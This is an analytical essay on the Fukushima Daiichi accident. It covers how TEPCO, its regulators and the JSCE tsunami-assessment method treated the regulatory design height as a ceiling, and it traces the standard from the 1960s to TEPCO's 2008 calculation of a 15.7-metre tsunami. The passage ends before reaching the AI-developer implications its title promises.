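# Regulatory minimums treated as safety ceilings at TEPCO before Fukushima, and what the case implies for AI developers

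## The accident, the organisations and the principle of operator responsibility

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and then a tsunami knocked out the power supply of a six-reactor plant on the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan. Three reactors melted down over the next four days. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had kept its tsunami defences at a height derived from a method its regulator accepted, although its own specialists had calculated a much higher wave. The case raises the question of what a company that runs a dangerous technology still owes the public once it has done what the rules require. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a version of this question.

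### The accident

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission to investigate the accident, and *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) describes what happened. When the earthquake struck at 14:46, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and Units 4, 5 and 6 were down for inspection. The three running reactors shut down automatically. A shutdown stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, which eventually melts unless water carries the heat away. Operators depended heavily on electricity to keep the water flowing and to check that it reached the reactors. The earthquake had damaged the equipment that linked the plant to the grid, and a back-up line from a neighbouring utility failed to feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. The emergency diesel generators started, but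 the tsunami, which peaked at 15:37, then flooded them, along with the switchgear that distributes power around the plant and the pumps that draw in seawater for cooling. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power, and Unit 3 lost its battery power before dawn on 13 March. Staff worked by flashlight, without readings from the reactors.

TEPCO later estimated from computer analysis that fuel damage began in Unit 1 that same evening, in Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and in Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3, and in the Unit 4 building after spreading there from Unit 3 through ventilation pipes. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The commission estimated that as much as 1,800 square kilometres of Fukushima Prefecture was contaminated enough to give a dose of 5 millisieverts a year or more, roughly twice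 what an average person receives from natural sources. It also left open whether the earthquake, as well as the tsunami, had damaged Unit 1, where a small coolant leak could have gone unnoticed.

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a study by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, drew on about 180 experts from 42 countries. It gives heights measured from a local harbour datum about 0.7 metres below mean sea level. The seawater pumps stood on the shore at 4 metres. The reactor and turbine buildings of Units 1 to 4, which housed emergency generators, stood at 10 metres, and Units 5 and 6 stood at 13 metres. The tsunami rose to about 14 metres around the main buildings, which put the pumps about 10 metres under water and the ground floors of Units 1 to 4 about 4 metres under. The only emergency generator that kept working was an air-cooled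 one belonging to Unit 6, on the higher ground, and Units 5 and 6 escaped core damage.

The original ground lay at 30 to 35 metres, and TEPCO created these levels by digging away more than 20 metres of soil and rock over a large area before it built. It did so partly to reach firm foundations but mainly, in the IAEA's reading, to reduce the cost of cooling water, since a plant closer to sea level needs smaller pumps and less power to run them. TEPCO judged from historical tsunami records that the lower ground would stay above any flood. Engineers call such a plant a "dry site" because everything important to safety stands above the design-basis flood, the highest water level the designers assume. Protection from flooding depends on that assumption, so the operator has to check it again as knowledge changes.

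### Who wrote the rules, who checked and who lobbied

TEPCO was the operator, the company licensed to run the plant. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power as part of national energy policy. It also housed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator from 2001 to 2012, which supervised the plants and accepted or rejected the operators' safety assessments. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) wrote the guidelines NISA used to judge those assessments. For example, the NSC issued a guideline on earthquake safety in 1981 and revised it in 2006. NISA then told the operators to reassess their existing plants against the new version, and TEPCO did the calculations and reported back.

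The Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC) represented the utilities collectively. It negotiated with the people who made the rules but had no power to make them itself. According to the Diet commission, TEPCO used the federation to oppose new safety regulations and to prolong talks about them. The commission said TEPCO did this because new rules could interfere with running the plants and weaken the company's position in lawsuits.

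In some areas the government had written few rules for anyone to check. In 1991 an NSC panel considered severe accident measures, meaning equipment and procedures for accidents worse than those a plant was designed for. It left these to the operators, relying on their technical competence, and declined to give the authorities power over the details. The IAEA found that before March 2011 no Japanese law or regulation required operators to reassess the full range of hazards at their sites, either at fixed intervals or when new knowledge came in. Several other countries had routinely done such periodic reviews since the early 1990s. The working standard for tsunami height was a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a non-governmental body, published in 2002 and that NISA accepted.

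So the rules TEPCO had to meet were a mixture of law, guidelines and accepted methods, with gaps. It was also not fully clear which public body could order an operator to deal with a new safety problem without delay.

### Prime responsibility

Under a settled principle of nuclear safety, the operator must keep the plant safe. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), known as SF-1 and co-sponsored by eight other international organisations, lists this first among its ten principles. Principle 1 places the "prime responsibility for safety" on the person or organisation responsible for the facility that creates the radiation risk. A licensed operator keeps this responsibility for the whole life of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers, builders and contractors have their own duties, but these do not reduce the operator's. A company that ran a plant without a licence would also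 be responsible for its safety.

Article 9 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, to which Japan is a party, contains the same idea. The treaty binds states, not companies, so the article places two duties on governments. They must ensure that prime responsibility for a nuclear installation rests with the licence holder, and they must take "appropriate steps" to ensure that the licence holder meets that responsibility.

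*Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, a set of IAEA requirements published in 2010 and current when the tsunami struck, is the most explicit text on whether an operator can meet its responsibility just by obeying the rules. It requires governments to stipulate that compliance with regulations "does not relieve" the operator of its prime responsibility. An operator that knows of a danger the rules do not cover must therefore still deal with it.

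The idea was not new. In 1979, after a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island asked for strict new standards but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It concluded that the industry also had to set and police its own standards. In its *Commission Recommendations*, it also placed responsibility for safe operation on the licence holder "in all circumstances", including the management of an accident, and added that someone must therefore make sure licence holders are competent to bear it.

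None of this had much force in Japan as a rule that an inspector could have enforced against TEPCO. The Japanese government's investigation committee pointed out in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report, that states may decide for themselves whether to adopt IAEA standards. Japan treated them as a reference. The Convention does bind Japan, but its preamble describes it as a commitment to fundamental principles rather than to detailed standards. The principle is better understood as the profession's shared account of what a good operator does. It has kept that standing since the accident. The IAEA (2025) still built on SF-1 when it drafted a new safety guide last year.

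SF-1 doesn't explain why it puts the operator first, but one can infer the reasons from the duties it lists under Principle 1: keeping up the necessary competence, training staff, maintaining procedures for all conditions, verifying the design and quality of equipment, and controlling radioactive material and waste. Only the organisation in charge of a plant can do these things. It holds the budget, and it can raise a wall, move a generator uphill or switch a reactor off. A regulator can order any of this, but the company has to carry it out.

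The operator also knows the plant best. Its engineers have the drawings and maintenance records, and can work out where water would come in. A regulator sees only what the operator submits and what its own inspectors find, and because it writes rules for many plants at once, it can easily miss the peculiarities of one stretch of coast. The operator is also usually the first to learn that something is wrong, and it can act the same week, whereas a regulator has to draft a rule, consult on it and defend it. In an emergency, there may be only minutes to act. On 11 March the control room staff had to make decisions on the spot, while the off-site centre through which NISA was supposed to communicate with the plant had lost power in the earthquake.

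One objection to this principle is that the company that knows most about a hazard also has to pay to remove it, and can keep quiet about what it knows. Control, knowledge and speed make the operator best able to act, but they give it no motive to do so. Principle 1 itself has no remedy for this. The limited remedy available lies in what the principle leaves to the state.

The preamble of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. This is consistent with Article 9 if the state is responsible for having a working system of control and the operator is responsible for the plant. Article 7 requires the state to provide safety rules, a licensing system, inspections and enforcement, up to taking the licence away. Article 8 requires a regulator with enough authority, competence, money and staff,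 and an "effective separation" between that regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. It is hard to see how an agency inside METI satisfied that last condition. Under Article 14, safety assessments must continue throughout a plant's life, operators must update them in the light of significant new information, and the regulator must have them reviewed. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011), which brings together the nuclear authorities of mostly wealthy countries, the operator is responsible for running the plant safely, and the regulator assesses how the operator carries out that responsibility and gives assurance about it.

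A regulator can also hide behind the principle. Japan's approach to severe accident measures looks, on paper, like operator responsibility in its purest form, since the authorities trusted the companies' expertise and left them to it. But nobody ensured that the companies did the work well, and so the second half of Article 9 was missing. NISA took a similar line on earthquake reinforcement, telling the operators to act on their own initiative instead of demanding it. The Diet commission, which called the accident "manmade" and blamed government, regulators and TEPCO together, regarded this kind of voluntarism as a way for the regulators to avoid their own duties. Leaving a company alone is a different thing from holding it responsible. (Prime responsibility is also different from liability law, which settles who pays for the damage afterwards.)

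### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

A regulatory minimum is the least that a rule, or a method the regulator accepts, requires of an operator. It becomes a safety ceiling when the operator sees no reason to exceed it. A wall may be the same height either way, but the operator's reason for building it no higher is different.

This distinction has long been part of radiation protection. Article 15 of the Convention requires states to ensure that doses to workers and the public stay as low as reasonably achievable, and also that nobody receives more than the legal limit. The IAEA explains in SF-1 that limits are the upper bound of what is legally acceptable, so they cannot by themselves ensure the best protection achievable in the circumstances. The operator must also "optimise", which means providing the highest level of safety that can reasonably be achieved. The passage concerns limits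 on dose and risk, so applying it to the height of a sea defence is an inference, but it seems a safe one because the principle of optimisation covers safety measures in general.

The word "reasonably" matters because optimisation allows an operator to weigh how likely an event is, how many people it could harm and what protection would cost. SF-1 also asks for safety "without unduly limiting" the use of the plant. An operator treats the minimum as a ceiling when it lets the standard decide how much protection is enough, not when it studies a wave higher than the standard, weighs it honestly and decides, perhaps mistakenly, against a bigger wall. The IAEA (1998) evidently saw rule-following as a starting point, since it named the first stage in the development of an organisation's safety culture "Safety based solely on rules and regulations".

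Motives are hard to observe from outside, and after an accident everyone involved has an interest in describing their own favourably. However, three kinds of conduct leave traces in studies, minutes and correspondence, and can serve as signs of motive.

A company may stop assessing hazards once it complies with regulations. Evidence of this would be a series of studies that ends when the regulator is satisfied, or new science that nobody at the company responds to. Such evidence is most informative where the law does not require reassessment, because any further study is then the company's own choice. The IAEA notes that TEPCO did reassess particular earthquake and tsunami hazards before 2011, even though Japan did not generally require operators to review their sites.

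A company may also continue its studies but set aside its own findings when they exceed the standard. This is more telling, because the company cannot plead ignorance, but it is also easier to misread. Scientists disagree, a trial calculation can be wrong, and a company is entitled to test a result before it spends heavily on it. It therefore matters whether the company set a date for deciding and took cheap precautions while it waited, such as protecting a generator room against water. The IAEA counted the lack of interim measures while trial calculations were still unconfirmed among the weaknesses of Japanese practice. Waiting for the regulator raises the same concern. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) has asked whether safety gains anything when licence holders wait for the regulator's decision before acting, and under the principle of prime responsibility it is difficult to answer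 yes.

The last sign is that a company cites compliance as proof of safety. Asked whether the plant is safe, it answers that the plant meets the standard. The Three Mile Island commission rejected this inference. Such an answer is weak evidence on its own, because nearly every regulated company talks this way in public, often on its lawyers' advice, and some of them do far more than the rules require. The same reasoning is stronger evidence when it appears in internal papers, where the company had no audience to reassure and a decision depended on it.

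All three signs assume that somebody else set the minimum and the company chose not to go beyond it, but Japan's utilities had some part in setting theirs. They negotiated over new rules through their federation and took part in the work on the tsunami method that NISA later accepted. A company that helps to set the minimum and then uses it as a defence has done more than mistake a minimum for a ceiling. How far this was true of TEPCO depends on where its tsunami standard came from.

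## How the tsunami standard was set, from the 1960s to 2002

TEPCO based its first tsunami standard on a tide reading from Onahama, a port south of the future plant. In 1960, a tsunami from an earthquake in Chile raised the sea there to 3.122 metres above the harbour datum. TEPCO used this figure in its applications, made between 1966 and 1972, to build the plant's six reactors, and the government licensed the plant on that basis. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres, less than a metre above the highest water level TEPCO expected. The government's investigation committee traced this history in its interim report (2011), in a chapter headed *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項* (roughly, "matters to examine in preventing accidents and limiting damage").

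Relying on a single reading, six years old when TEPCO filed the first application, for a plant meant to run for decades looked more reasonable then than it does now. Engineers could not yet routinely simulate a tsunami on a computer, so they had little to check a measured height against. Japan had started building sea walls after 1960, and in 1968 the new walls kept out most of a tsunami from an earthquake off Tokachi. That must have strengthened confidence in defences sized for recent tsunamis. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, planners also believed that the Fukushima area had minimal seismic activity and had never suffered earthquake damage.

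But the Onahama reading came from a tsunami caused by an earthquake on the other side of the Pacific. It gave no information about the tsunami that a large earthquake close to Fukushima might cause. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) later pointed out that tsunamis that start near Japan generally cause more damage than those that cross the Pacific.

### Severe accident measures after 1991

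If a wave exceeded the design height, the plant would depend on its severe accident measures, which the NSC had left to the operators in 1991. The industry ministry, then called MITI, asked the utilities to prepare such measures and report on them, but it did this through administrative guidance (official requests with no legal force). The measures therefore stayed voluntary, as a committee of nuclear engineers noted in *Proposal Strategy and Policy on Nuclear Safety for No-More Severe Accidents* (2021).

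The operators considered only accidents that begin inside a plant, such as equipment failures or staff errors. They left out earthquakes and floods, which can disable many systems at once. Shunsuke Kondo, a University of Tokyo professor who had chaired the NSC's working group on the subject, explained the omission to the government's committee, which reported his account in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. The group relied on probabilistic safety assessment, a technique for estimating how often each chain of failures would damage a reactor core. In 1992 Japan had no established way to apply it to earthquakes. The group knew of an American study of five plants which found that earthquakes and fires could be major causes of core damage, but it thought that measures designed for internal accidents would also work in an earthquake, "as long as plant state does not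 go over the cliff-edge".

A cliff edge is a point at which a slightly larger hazard causes a sudden loss of safety functions. Flooding is close to a textbook case, because a slight rise in otherwise harmless water can disable everything in a switchgear room. Kondo's condition therefore excluded the kind of accident that a tsunami was most likely to cause.

Kondo also accepted that by about 2001 the technique was good enough to use for earthquakes. He had intended to include external hazards in the second round of the operators' ten-yearly safety reviews. In 2003 NISA made those reviews mandatory by law, but it stopped receiving and checking the operators' probabilistic assessments and accident management reports as part of the reviews.

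The Diet commission found that the equipment the operators had chosen for severe accidents was weaker than the regulated equipment for normal operation. That weakness defeats the equipment's purpose, since operators need it only when the regulated equipment has failed. At Fukushima Daiichi, for example, the accident plans relied on the fire-protection system as a backup for putting water into a reactor. Designers had given that system the lowest of three seismic grades and the reactor's main cooling systems the highest. According to the interim report, investigators found many of the fire-protection system's outdoor pipes and hydrants damaged after the accident, possibly by the shaking, with breaks in several places.

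The rules on electricity had a similar gap. The NSC's design guideline required a plant to survive a short loss of all AC power, but in the commentary the NSC told operators not to plan for a long one, because staff could be expected to restore a power line or a diesel generator. The engineers' committee thought that Japan's regulatory requirements had fallen behind the rest of the world, though its practice on severe accidents had not necessarily done so. This made the design-basis tsunami more important for a coastal plant, which had little further protection if a larger tsunami struck.

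### Who wrote the JSCE method

Tsunami planning changed after 1993, when an earthquake off south-west Hokkaido caused a tsunami that devastated the island of Okushiri. In 1983 the government had advised planners on tsunami-prone coasts to plan for the largest well-documented tsunami of roughly the previous 200 years. In 1997 seven government agencies issued a new guide. Planners now had to compare the largest reliably recorded tsunami with the one that the largest earthquake conceivable on current knowledge would produce, and prepare for the higher of the two.

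The utilities responded with a joint research project on tsunami assessment. In 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) set up a Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee to combine the results with other recent research into a standard method. No regulator had asked for this, and the interim report treats the whole sequence as part of the industry's voluntary research. It does not record who paid the society's own costs.

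Nobuo Shuto, a professor at Iwate Prefectural University, chaired the subcommittee. Its members included academics, researchers from the utilities and staff of the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry, the utilities' research body. The institute and TEPCO helped run the secretariat, which prepared the papers and put forward proposals. The English edition of the method lists a chair, 35 members and 15 secretaries but not their employers, so it does not show how many worked for the companies that would use the method.

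Independent experts took part, including Fumihiko Imamura, a tsunami engineer at Tohoku University, and Kenji Satake, a seismologist whose work JSCE cited in defining the type of earthquake later at the centre of the dispute. But the companies that would have to pay for higher defences also helped frame the questions. The Diet commission described the process as unclear and criticised "the improper involvement of the electric power companies".

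### How the method worked

An engineer using the JSCE method starts with the past tsunami that affected the site most, if reliable records of its height survive. The engineer then models the fault that caused it as a rectangle of a certain length, width, depth and tilt, whose two sides slip past each other by a certain distance. A computer simulates the resulting wave, and the engineer compares its height with the recorded height at many points along the coast. JSCE set two tests based on the ratio of recorded to calculated height at each point. The geometric mean of the ratios, K, must be between 0.95 and 1.05, so that the model is about right on average. Their geometric standard deviation, κ, must be below 1.45, which limits the scatter.

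The next step is to imagine future earthquakes. The method divides the sea floor into source regions and gives each one a standard fault model, whose magnitude matches the largest earthquake needed to explain the historical tsunami there. JSCE used moment magnitude, Mw, which it calculated from the physical size of the rupture:

M₀ = μLWD and log M₀ = 1.5Mw + 9.1

M₀ is the seismic moment in newton metres, μ the stiffness of the rock, L and W the length and width of the fault, and D the distance it slips. An increase of 0.1 in magnitude raises the moment by about 41 per cent.

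The engineer then runs a "parametric study", a large number of simulations in which the fault's position, depth, direction and tilt, and the direction of slip, vary within a reasonable range. The factors with the most influence come first. Once the engineer has found the combination that is worst for the site, the lesser factors vary around it. The highest wave at the plant in any of these runs becomes the design tsunami, and adding the average high tide gives the design water level. (The engineer also finds the lowest water level, since a retreating sea can leave the pumps with nothing to draw in.)

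Finally, the engineer checks that the design tsunami exceeds every recorded and calculated historical tsunami at the site, and that the simulated waves together exceed the historical records nearby. JSCE found that its method gave heights averaging twice those of past tsunamis.

This method improved on the Onahama tide reading by taking account of local earthquakes, the shape of the sea floor and some of the uncertainty about how a fault might move. It also doubled the historical height, a generous-sounding margin that people who later had to judge the method found persuasive. The size of that margin depended on the earthquakes in the historical record, so if the record for a stretch of coast contained no large tsunami, the doubled height would still be small.

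### What the method left out

The parametric study did not vary the magnitude directly. JSCE said that varying the other parameters allowed for uncertainty in the magnitude, but changing the position and tilt of a moderate earthquake does not turn it into a great one. This choice reflected JSCE's assumption that, where earthquakes had repeatedly struck a plate boundary, the largest one in each source region "would have already occurred". Many seismologists made the same assumption at the time, and JSCE took it from a standard map of Japan's earthquake zones. But written records cover only a few centuries, and great earthquakes may recur at longer intervals.

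The assumption mattered most for what seismologists call tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips slowly and over a long distance, close to the deep-sea trench where one plate dives beneath another. People on land may feel only moderate shaking before a very large wave arrives. JSCE listed these earthquakes among the types to consider along the Pacific coast, but it placed their sources only where history recorded them, mainly off Sanriku in the north, where one struck in 1896, and off Boso in the south, where another struck in 1677. The relevant precedent for the stretch between them, off Fukushima, was an ordinary plate-boundary earthquake that struck nearer the shore in 1938.

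JSCE's model of the 1896 earthquake had a magnitude of 8.3 and a slip of 9.7 metres, compared with 7.8 and 2.3 metres for its model of the 1938 earthquake. The maximum magnitude for the 1938 earthquake's region was 7.9, so an engineer who followed the method at Fukushima Daiichi would never simulate an 1896-type earthquake directly offshore, however many runs the parametric study included.

The method also started only from tsunamis with fairly reliable height records. It would therefore exclude an older, larger tsunami known perhaps from sand it had deposited inland. The government's committee criticised JSCE for not warning users of this limit. JSCE did disclose that it left out volcanic eruptions and meteorites as too infrequent, did not model landslides separately, and dealt only with the water level, leaving the force of the wave and the movement of sand for later research.

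In July 2000 Shuto asked the secretariat whether a tsunami larger than the assumed one would cause critical problems at a plant. He also asked whether the subcommittee was trying to guarantee that important equipment would stay dry, or whether it would accept that a larger wave might come and consider how to deal with one. The secretariat chose the guarantee. It argued that an approach that allowed for a larger wave was hard to adopt because a nuclear plant must never release radioactivity. It also argued that the new method would cover the uncertainty by producing higher estimates.

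This argument is backwards, because worse consequences from a flood are a stronger reason to plan for one that exceeds the estimate. A member of the secretariat from the utilities' research institute later gave the government's committee a more practical explanation. He said that planning for a larger wave would have made the calculated height less important and raised the question of how much to spend on something that would not happen. He added that the group had meant to go step by step and later took up the problem through research on probabilities.

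The subcommittee returned to the issue in November 2000, when the secretariat proposed multiplying the calculated height by a correction factor of 1.0, which would add no further margin. It argued that the method's highest waves already exceeded about 98 per cent of historical tsunami heights. One participant asked whether they should allow for a larger wave. Shuto suggested keeping 1.0 for the time being and leaving room to revise it, and the subcommittee agreed. Imamura told investigators that members understood the importance of a safety factor but did not discuss it in depth because it came up at the end of the work.

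In March 2000 a team from the utilities' federation had also told members that a tsunami could submerge the motors of the seawater pumps, which was why its height mattered so much. Witnesses described an unspoken division of labour in the industry, in which civil engineers calculated the water level and built any sea wall, and plant engineers dealt with the rest. So the civil engineers, who understood how uncertain the height was, had no part in deciding what to do at the plant if their estimate proved wrong.

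### NISA's acceptance and TEPCO's 5.7 metres

NISA's technical staff asked for an explanation of the method shortly before JSCE published it. On 29 January 2002, TEPCO and others from the secretariat told them that the method gave the maximum tsunami for construction purposes, and that science could not absolutely rule out a higher one. NISA therefore knew from the outset that this maximum was an engineering convention and not a physical limit. TEPCO told investigators that it had understood the remaining risk to be sufficiently small.

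JSCE published the method in February 2002, and the utilities applied it voluntarily. In March TEPCO calculated tsunami heights of 5.4 to 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi and 5.1 to 5.2 metres for the neighbouring Fukushima Daini. (A later TEPCO summary gave 5.4 to 6.1 metres for Daiichi.) TEPCO raised the motors of seawater pumps that cooled an emergency diesel generator at Unit 6, so their lower edge stood at 5.8 metres. The federation collected the utilities' results and reported them to NISA, which gave no particular instructions in reply.

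No law required TEPCO to recalculate the tsunami height, but it replaced the licensed height of 3.1 metres with 5.7 metres and altered equipment to match. This suggests that it did not regard meeting the terms of its licence as enough. However, it raised the motors only 10 centimetres above the new height, although it had just told its regulator that a higher wave was possible.

NISA never formally fixed 5.7 metres as a limit, and no statute or ordinance contained a tsunami height for any plant. Ministry ordinances specified the safety performance a reactor had to achieve, and NISA used standards from professional societies for technical details. The NSC's guidelines were not legal requirements. JSCE noted that the design guideline only required designers to consider the effect of tsunamis, but expected that the guideline "will not create problems in the near future".

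NISA had a procedure for endorsing a society's standard, in which it carried out a technical evaluation and considered outside experts' views. The Diet commission found that NISA accepted this method without examining its validity. A later exchange at the NSC suggests that the acceptance was informal. In February 2003, a member of a working group revising the NSC's seismic guideline asked how a private society's method came to be used in safety reviews. The NSC's officials answered that the method had some standing because people involved in the government's 1997 guide had helped write it, and that nothing better was available. They expected it to go through a more open process, with public comment, when another industry body put it into its own guidelines. One official told investigators that he had simply thought it a good method because it gave about twice the height of past tsunamis.

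At the group's next meeting, a member said that if tsunamis mattered, the NSC should write its own guideline on them, and that otherwise it could leave them to the regulator. The group's leader put the question off, and the working group did not discuss tsunamis again. The NSC's 2006 guideline was the first to require designers always to consider tsunamis, including very rare ones, but it gave no height or calculation method. The JSCE method filled that gap and, according to JSCE's history of the work, became the basis for a chapter of the Japan Electric Association's seismic design guidelines in 2008.

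The regulatory minimum at Fukushima Daiichi was a method for calculating tsunami height that the industry had helped devise. This could have worked well, because a method can be updated for new science faster than a law can. But someone had to decide when new science required a change, and that question arose within months.

### The long-term evaluation of July 2002

On 31 July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body that assesses earthquake hazards, published its long-term evaluation of the sea area from northern Sanriku to Boso. It concluded that a magnitude-8 class tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench in that area, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

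The headquarters counted three such earthquakes along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. It estimated the chance of another within 30 years at about 20 per cent somewhere along the trench and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. In March 2003 it graded its confidence in the forecast from A to D, giving the expected size an A but the location and the probability each a C, meaning rather low.

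Seismologists disagreed about the forecast. The government's committee reported interviews with several of them in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading supporter of the forecast, argued that the historical record was too short to show that Fukushima was exempt. Many seismologists believed that a plate's age determined how strongly it stuck to its neighbour, and so what size of earthquake it could produce. Shimazaki also said that tsunami earthquakes happened where the plates stuck together weakly, so this theory gave no reason to expect them in one part of the trench but not another.

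Those who doubted the forecast held the conventional view that tsunami earthquakes occurred only in specific areas. Earthquakes were widely thought to repeat past patterns, and four centuries of records suggested that those nearer the shore off Fukushima did not exceed about magnitude 7.5. The forecast also gave little detail about how an earthquake there would unfold, because the headquarters had not published a fault model that engineers could use to calculate a tsunami.

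Other parts of the government were cautious too. Before publication, the Cabinet Office's disaster management division had the headquarters warn in the preface that data on past earthquakes were limited and that users should consider this when planning countermeasures. The committee found that the warning reflected a general concern about the quality of such forecasts and was not aimed at the tsunami earthquake in particular. The Central Disaster Management Council, which sets national disaster policy, then considered which earthquakes Japan should prepare for. Many members of its expert panel wanted to include places without a past record, but the panel's final report in 2006 left out the tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Officials explained that including an earthquake created a legal duty to plan for it, which required persuasive evidence.

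TEPCO could therefore point to real scientific disagreement, and judges later differed over how much weight the forecast deserved. The 2011 earthquake left the argument partly unresolved. Almost nobody had expected a magnitude-9 earthquake there, and some scientists regard it as two kinds of tsunami earthquake at once, one near the trench and one closer to land. Shimazaki later withdrew his theory because the tsunami had come from a place where the plates were strongly stuck.

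Yet an operator did not have to know which side was right to take the forecast seriously. A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. Someone who gave the forecast only a one in ten chance of being right would be left with about 1 in 5,000 a year, for an event that might disable several reactors at once. In 2003 an NSC committee provisionally proposed that the health risk from nuclear energy should not exceed about 1 in a million a year. The two figures measure different things, since a flood does not always lead to a release of radiation or a release to deaths, but the gap is wide enough to justify calculating the risk. The Council's reason for waiting also applied less well to TEPCO, because the Council was deciding whether to impose plans on whole stretches of coast, while TEPCO had to decide about a few sites where a mistake could be catastrophic.

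JSCE's subcommittee considered the forecast in its research on probabilities, rather than as a reason to change the design height. Its method for setting design heights started from past tsunamis, so it had no direct way to handle one that had not yet happened. In the probability research, the subcommittee included both scientific views as branches of a "logic tree", a diagram that assigns a weight to each possibility. It set the weights by surveying its own members and outside experts, counting each seismologist's answer four times. The subcommittee regarded this work as a prototype, and it began revising the method for design heights only in 2009. JSCE acknowledged in its 2016 edition that the 2002 method had been used to set the assumed tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, and that the society and its engineers had faced criticism for it.

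In the meantime, an engineer could have moved JSCE's existing model of the 1896 earthquake south to the trench off Fukushima and run the same simulation. TEPCO had this done in 2008, and the result was a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

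## TEPCO's own tsunami calculation and the decision to wait, 2006 to 2011

TEPCO calculated the 15.7-metre tsunami during the back-check, the reassessment of existing plants that NISA ordered after the NSC revised its earthquake guideline in September 2006. The NSC revised the guideline in light of the 1995 Kobe earthquake. Operators also had to confirm that their plants were safe from tsunamis "reasonably postulated to hit in a very low probability" during the plants' service lives.

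The NSC did not define "very low" numerically, so TEPCO could meet the guideline only by making a judgement that NISA's reviewers would accept. The reviewers might well reject a judgement that ignored a forecast from the government's own earthquake headquarters.

### The back-check falls behind

TEPCO first planned to file its final back-check report in June 2009 and later moved the date to January 2016. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) attributes the delay to a July 2007 earthquake off Niigata, on the opposite coast of Japan, which damaged the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Four days after the earthquake, METI told operators to take account of its lessons. TEPCO carried out extra geological surveys and added an interim report to reassure the public sooner. It filed interim reports for one reactor at each Fukushima plant in March 2008 and for the others in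 April and June 2009. These reports dealt with earthquake shaking, and TEPCO announced that it would cover tsunamis in the final report.

NISA issued further instructions in September 2008, and that December TEPCO dropped its deadline for the final report without announcing a new one. By December 2010, TEPCO planned internally to file the report sometime between fiscal 2011 and fiscal 2015, which ended in March 2016.

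The obstacles were real, since a survey at sea needs ships, special equipment and the agreement of local residents, and all the utilities were competing for the same engineers. But these problems mainly delayed the work on earthquakes, and TEPCO had a tsunami result within months of deciding to look for one. Because tsunamis belonged in the final report, every delay to the geological work also postponed NISA's review of TEPCO's tsunami height. NISA did not press the company. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the agency tacitly accepted a long delay in reinforcing plants to meet the new guideline, and that TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement at Units 1 to 3 by March 2011.

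### Two cliff edges

By 2006 TEPCO also had good evidence of what a tsunami above the design height would do. In December 2004 a tsunami from a great earthquake off Sumatra flooded the seawater pumps of a nuclear plant at Madras in India. Partly in response, NISA held a Flooding Study Group from January to July 2006, which TEPCO attended as an observer. The group assumed that the sea stayed one metre above the ground around a plant's main buildings indefinitely. Under that assumption, water would enter through openings and disable much of the electrical equipment and many of the motor-driven pumps.

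A trainee at TEPCO's head office studied the same question for Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi and worked out the damage and possible countermeasures at a series of rising water levels. TEPCO acknowledged in 2013 that some of those countermeasures still looked useful, but it had not considered them seriously because it trusted the JSCE method to overestimate the wave. TEPCO has also pointed out that neither study covered how likely such a tsunami was. This is accurate, but it does not weaken their findings about the consequences.

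*TEPCO and its governance*, by the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama, gives the most detailed account of what happened inside the company. It is a chapter of a ten-year review of the accident and draws heavily on court records. Okuyama identifies two cliff edges at the plant. At about 6 metres, just above the design height, the sea would swamp the seawater pumps and the reactors would lose their means of removing heat. At 10 metres, the ground level of Units 1 to 4, the water would enter the buildings and reach the power supply.

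The layout of the buildings made a tsunami above 10 metres especially dangerous. The emergency generators of Units 1, 3 and 5 were underground, as were the emergency high-voltage switchboards of Units 2 to 5. The battery-backed DC supplies of Units 1, 2 and 4 were at the bottom of the basements. Units 2, 4 and 6 also had air-cooled generators on the ground floor, but TEPCO had put no key power equipment any higher. Having several of each device therefore helped little, because one flood could reach them all. Okuyama puts the probability of damage to the core and its containment at close to one once the sea passed 10 metres.

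A 12-metre wave and a 15.7-metre wave do much the same harm at a plant like this. An operator needs to know how likely the water is to rise above 10 metres, and can learn this without determining the exact height of the worst wave.

### The 15.7-metre result

TEPCO's tsunami specialists were civil engineers at head office, in a centre the company had set up to recover from the Niigata earthquake. Around December 2007 they decided to adopt the long-term evaluation, the government forecast that allowed for a large tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. According to Okuyama, they believed that TEPCO needed much stronger tsunami defences to comply with the 2006 guideline. They thought the regulatory minimum had risen, while the company's design height still came from the old method.

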